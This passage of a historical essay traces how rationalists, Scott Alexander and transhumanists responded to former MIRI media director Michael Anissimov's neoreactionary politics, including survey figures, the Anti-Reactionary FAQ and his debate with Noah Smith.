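Rationalists mostly argued with neoreaction's ideas and said little about Anissimov himself. The main exception was the blogger Scott Alexander, who answered Anissimov's claims at length. Yudkowsky rejected the movement but apparently never discussed his former media director's part in it. Transhumanists outside the institute published almost no response.

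### His former colleagues

Muehlhauser's friendly farewell of March 2013 seems to be the last thing anyone at MIRI published about Anissimov. More Right was running within two months, but nobody who had worked with him appears to have commented publicly on what he wrote there. They may have been loyal, embarrassed or uninterested. MIRI was also trying to look like a research institute, so it had little reason to draw attention to a former employee's views on monarchy.

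In a November 2013 TechCrunch article, Klint Finley wrote that Anissimov had been media director of the "Thiel-backed Machine Intelligence Institute", a slight misnaming of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He included this in a list of connections to Peter Thiel, the PayPal founder, who had written that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible. The list also mentioned that the co-founder of Yarvin's start-up held one of the first Thiel Fellowships. Finley wrote that he was not alleging a conspiracy, and he did not claim that Anissimov had picked up his politics at MIRI.

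Yudkowsky replied by adding a note to a November 2012 LessWrong thread that had asked why Moldbug was so popular there. He wrote that Moldbug was not popular on LessWrong and that journalists such as Finley had found it convenient to pretend otherwise. He attributed whatever following Moldbug had there to Yarvin's early comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong had split, and referred readers to Alexander's rebuttal of neoreaction. The note is undated, but it must be later than 22 November 2013, the date *Neoreactionary movement* gives for Finley's article.

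This was unfair to Finley. He had written only that neoreactionaries cropped up on LessWrong and another site having "cryptic conversations", and he called neoreaction an extreme minority position. The note is also a rather weak repudiation. Yudkowsky denies that the movement is popular and points to someone else's arguments against it, but doesn't mention Anissimov or MIRI.

Yudkowsky's stronger statement, that he was "actively hostile to neoreaction", is not in the note. It may come from a Tumblr post of 8 April 2016, which RationalWiki cites as evidence that he still wanted nothing to do with the movement. If so, he wrote it more than three years after Anissimov left. His position by then is clear, because even Elizabeth Sandifer, a mocking critic, vouched for it. Shortly before publishing *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, which discusses Yudkowsky alongside Yarvin and Nick Land, she wrote in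 Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016) that he "repudiates the philosophy in explicit terms".

### More Right's reception on LessWrong

When LessWrong's readers learned of More Right, several were glad that its subjects would be discussed elsewhere. The forum discouraged political argument because its regulars thought party loyalty impaired people's reasoning. One reader hoped the new blog would draw discussions of race and seduction technique away from LessWrong. Another agreed, although some of those discussions interested him.

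Most complaints were about the closed comments. The editors thought emailed letters would keep the quality up. Critics replied that even a small inconvenience deters many people, and that those who persisted would be the loudest and not necessarily the most useful.

A few readers objected to the content. One, who lived in Russia, wanted to answer a passing remark by "Mike", presumably Anissimov, that Putin was a successful and efficient authoritarian. He listed corruption, nepotism, a barely functioning public sector and growing ethnic divisions, but the rule nearly deterred him from replying because he doubted that the list was worth an email.

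LessWrong's surveys give some idea of how many users shared More Right's politics. In 2012, 30 of 1,195 respondents, or 2.5 per cent, described themselves as reactionary or "Moldbuggian". In 2016, 28 of 3,060, or 0.9 per cent, described themselves as neoreactionary. A figure of 3 per cent also circulated on the forum. It may be the 2012 result rounded up or come from a survey between those two.

The number of neoreactionaries in the surveys hardly changed between 2012 and 2016, while the number of respondents more than doubled. Some neoreactionaries had probably left by then, since *Neoreactionary movement* reports that many took offence at Yudkowsky's rejection and moved to the comments on Alexander's blog. The surveys also counted only people who accepted the label, not others who found the ideas interesting.

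### The Anti-Reactionary FAQ

Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of LessWrong's best-known writers, had already published a long and deliberately sympathetic summary of reactionary thought. He later worried that he had given the movement better arguments than its members used. In his October 2013 FAQ on Slate Star Codex, he set out to attack what the members really believed, with Yarvin and Anissimov as his main opponents. He chose Anissimov partly because Anissimov was "unusually willing to state Reactionary theories plainly" and to give his evidence.

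Anissimov had claimed that society was in severe decline and cited specific measures as evidence. Alexander asked for long, unmistakable trends that appeared in most rich countries. This standard was demanding but reasonable, since reactionaries blamed the decline they saw on a change they thought had been going on throughout the West since the French Revolution.

Anissimov had relied on a newspaper report that the American suicide rate rose between 1999 and 2010. Alexander pointed out that the rate had fallen by about 20 per cent between 1960 and 2002, and that the British rate had peaked in 1905. Anissimov had also used a chart of government debt that ignored inflation and economic growth. He replaced it when Alexander objected, but Alexander read the new one as showing that debt fell gradually from the Second World War until the military spending of the Reagan years.

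Anissimov's source on happiness reported a decline in the United States but no change in Britain, and a larger collection of studies found happiness rising in 19 of 26 countries. Anissimov had also cited a paper to show that people were becoming less willing to wait for rewards. Alexander found that the paper compared countries and contained almost no evidence of change over time. The closest it came to a comparison over time suggested the opposite trend, since 68 per cent of a recent American sample chose to wait, compared with about 41 per cent in an earlier survey, but Alexander sensibly gave this little weight.

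Alexander's argument about crime was weaker. He put the current British murder rate at 1.2 per 100,000 people and called it lower than the Victorian average. But according to the history he quotes, the rate had dropped to 1 or less by the end of the 1880s and fell further after 1900. By his own figures, Britain had more murders per head in 2013 than at the start of the twentieth century, even though modern medicine saves many victims who would once have died. This gives Anissimov a better case than Alexander allowed, though it doesn't show that democracy was to blame.

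In February 2014, Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that Anissimov's recent Facebook posts on rising crime had "mostly changed my opinion on the matter". The next month he added a warning to his FAQ that he no longer endorsed all of it and that the section on decline was weaker than it should be. He also accepted a complaint from other reactionaries that he had treated them all as if they agreed with Anissimov.

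### Kings, debt and civil war

Anissimov's case for monarchy was partly financial. In a passage that TechCrunch quotes, he says that "demotist" systems, meaning those ruled in the name of the people, are less financially stable than aristocratic ones, with more recessions, more debt and more market crashes. He also says they waste so much that each dollar does less for the average person.

Anissimov applies the word "demotist" to communism as well as democracy, so the collapse of a communist economy counts against a category that also includes Switzerland. Alexander usually thought it pointless to argue about definitions, but he made an exception for this one. The definition affects how to classify North Korea, whose rulers inherit absolute power. Anissimov could call it communist, and therefore demotist, but Noah Smith, the economist who later debated him, called it the only recent kinglike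 system he knew of.

A fair test would compare the finances of similarly rich monarchies and democracies, but the debt chart followed a single democracy over time. Alexander also noted that the American government could borrow at very low interest rates. Lenders who expected democracy to end in bankruptcy would presumably have charged more.

To answer the argument about stability, Alexander imagined telling Elizabeth I, whose family had faced six rebellions in two generations, that Britain had since gone three hundred years without a civil war except over its colonies. He thought she would suspect a joke or a miracle.

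The six rebellions are good evidence against the idea that kings bring order, but the three hundred years of peace are weaker evidence for democracy. The peace was shorter than that, because a Jacobite army invaded England in 1745 to put the Stuarts back on the throne. Most British men also could not vote before the 1880s, so Anissimov could have argued that much of the peace came under a king and a powerful landed aristocracy. But the Jacobites were fighting over which family should inherit the crown, and a country without a ruling dynasty does not have that kind of war.

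Finley's reading list includes Anissimov's post "Empirical Claims of Neoreaction" and a separate response to it by Alexander. Alexander said the FAQ drew only a couple of brief rebuttals, which he answered briefly before the exchange died down. He took some of the blame for this, because he had been trying to keep his comment threads from turning hostile. The best account of how Anissimov defended monarchy after the FAQ is therefore Alexander's report of the February 2014 video debate with Smith.

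### The debate with Noah Smith

Anissimov conceded more than Alexander expected. He blamed modern society for isolation, depression and weak civic life, but readily granted that urbanisation and industry had caused some of this. He also said that returning to monarchs and aristocrats might not work, and that even the society of fifty years earlier had seemed more stable and connected. This puzzled Alexander, who remembered him as "pretty set on monarchies and aristocrats". Two months earlier, Anissimov had made the abolition of democracy one of his core premises.

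Anissimov still argued that democracies inevitably degenerate into tyranny. Alexander, following on screen, badly wanted Smith to reply that democracies have hardly ever done so, while monarchies quite often have. Smith said that modern, less traditional societies were richer and more successful in almost every way. Anissimov credited America's success to its land, natural resources and victory in the Second World War, but Smith pointed out that Russia had had all of these. When Anissimov brought up China's growth, Smith replied that everyone in Asia had got rich, whatever their government, and that China had been the last to do so.

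Anissimov then said that theory, not empirical evidence, should settle such questions. This was a strange position for someone who had spent the previous autumn arguing from charts of crime and debt, because it would rule out his own numbers as well as Alexander's.

Anissimov also repeated his May 2013 claim that monarchies vary more in quality than democracies. Smith agreed but said this was no reason to expect monarchies to be better on average. Alexander compared them to hospital patients, whose health varies more than other people's, though the healthiest patients are not healthier than everyone outside the hospital. He also wondered why none of Saudi Arabia's many aristocrats were outstanding if high variance was such an advantage.

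Anissimov's strongest argument was about national unity. He said that America felt to him like a place where a lot of people happened to live next to each other, not like a country. Alexander thought this was a good point, but argued that unity comes from people already agreeing, and that liberalism is a way of managing disagreement. Smith similarly argued that people in a state with a single vision have to fight over what it should be, and that the losers resent it.

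Alexander thought both men had been too polite for the debate to achieve much. He would have pressed Anissimov for specific policies, such as how to turn the existing rich into the public-spirited aristocrats he wanted. Anissimov had answered in the debate that real aristocrats would give something back, for instance by sponsoring festivals.

### Transhumanists outside the institute

Some transhumanists had evidently questioned Anissimov about his politics before he wrote his essay of 23 May 2013, but they seem to have done so mostly in conversation. Neither the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies nor its co-founder James Hughes appears to have published a reply. The institute was the obvious place for one, since its readers had argued in 2011 about Anissimov's views on AI. Hughes had also long promoted what he called democratic transhumanism, which is close to the opposite of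 the aristocracy Anissimov favored.

The silence of rationalists and transhumanists is hard to interpret. They may have thought no reply was needed, since More Right was a small blog and Anissimov said that most transhumanists were not reactionaries.

### How much did the two groups overlap?

In her 2016 essay on Eruditorum Press, Sandifer wrote that the people around Yudkowsky's ideas "intersect with neoreaction somewhat heavily". She gave Anissimov as an example because of his book on democracy and his blog's name, but didn't mention his job at the Singularity Institute, which was his strongest connection to those people.

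Her other examples are mixed. One of them, Alexander, had written one of the most widely linked refutations of neoreaction. Yarvin had commented on the blog where Yudkowsky got his start, and both men had received money from Thiel. These facts show that the two groups were close, but not that either produced the other. Her better evidence comes from people who had been active on LessWrong, who recalled a vocal neoreactionary contingent and a larger number willing to take its ideas seriously. The surveys didn't measure that willingness, so they don't contradict this part of the recollection.

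The blogger nydwracu, who was active in both circles, had accused her of smearing rationalists. A commenter who is evidently nydwracu wrote beneath the essay that perhaps a third of rationalists had not blocked Anissimov. If that is roughly right, most rationalists wanted nothing to do with him, but a sizeable minority didn't mind him.

Rationalists also disagreed about how to treat Sandifer's book. In Eruditorum Press' *Basilisk a Reaction*, she reported that Yudkowsky had told people to stop talking about the book and would refer to it only as "[CENSORED]". Others reviewed it at great length, one in roughly ten parts.

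According to RationalWiki's article, MIRI's goal closely resembles the neoreactionary one because a single Friendly AI would rule for everyone's good. The comparison is partly right, since nobody could vote such an AI out. But under Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would have taken its aims from everyone, whereas Anissimov wanted the rulers' own judgment to count for more than the public's.

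In *Reliable Sources*, the pseudonymous essayist TracingWoodgrains argued that rationalists and neoreactionaries were distinct groups that didn't much like each other. He blamed the association on David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator and prolific RationalWiki editor, who he said had made much of one passing sentence in the TechCrunch article. TracingWoodgrains admitted that he was close to the story and had strong opinions about it. One reader objected that the groups were no longer separate, if they ever had been, and cited a party Yarvin had held after Manifest, a forecasting conference.

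Sandifer's essay and RationalWiki are not fully independent sources because of Gerard's involvement. Sandifer discussed her argument with him on her podcast, and TracingWoodgrains describes the two as close friends from their years on Wikipedia. The people who call the overlap small are not fully independent either, since most are rationalists or their friends.

Alexander didn't mention Anissimov in *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, written ten years after he first took an interest in the movement. He described neoreaction as "a few hundred very online people" and said it had gone nowhere. The movement had expected conservatives to rally behind competent elites, but in 2016 they chose Donald Trump, a populist. Putin's invasion of Ukraine then undermined its belief in capable autocrats. Alexander doubted that writing the FAQ had been worth it, because both supporters and enemies assumed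 that anyone who engaged with neoreaction must like it.

If his estimate of about 300 neoreactionaries was right, the 30 who answered LessWrong's 2012 survey would have been a tenth of the movement, but only one in forty of the survey's respondents. This crude calculation suggests how both sides could be right, since a substantial share of neoreactionaries may have used LessWrong even though they were a very small part of the forum.

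One LessWrong user described finding the same ring of truth first in the forum's essays, then in seduction advice, then in authoritarian ways of running meetups, and then in claims about race. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *A grand anticlimax*, complained that The New York Times had covered the route from rationalism to extremism and ignored the opposite one. He thought that rationalism could also be an "off-ramp" from extremism, because it can teach people how to react when they find that mainstream sources are confidently wrong. Anissimov fits neither description neatly, since he said that transhumanism and Yarvin had led to his own conversion.

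The community's own reference page, *Criticisms of The Rationalist Movement*, calls neoreaction "notoriously adjacent" but notes that Yudkowsky and Alexander had both rejected it. The argument has since shifted to whom rationalists socialize with. On LessWrong, in 2025 or later, one critic complained of repeatedly meeting Yarvin at rationalist parties. Another person replied that Anissimov was one of a few early converts. With companies now racing to build superintelligence, that person thought it was probably for the best that all factions came to such events, since some of them might listen.
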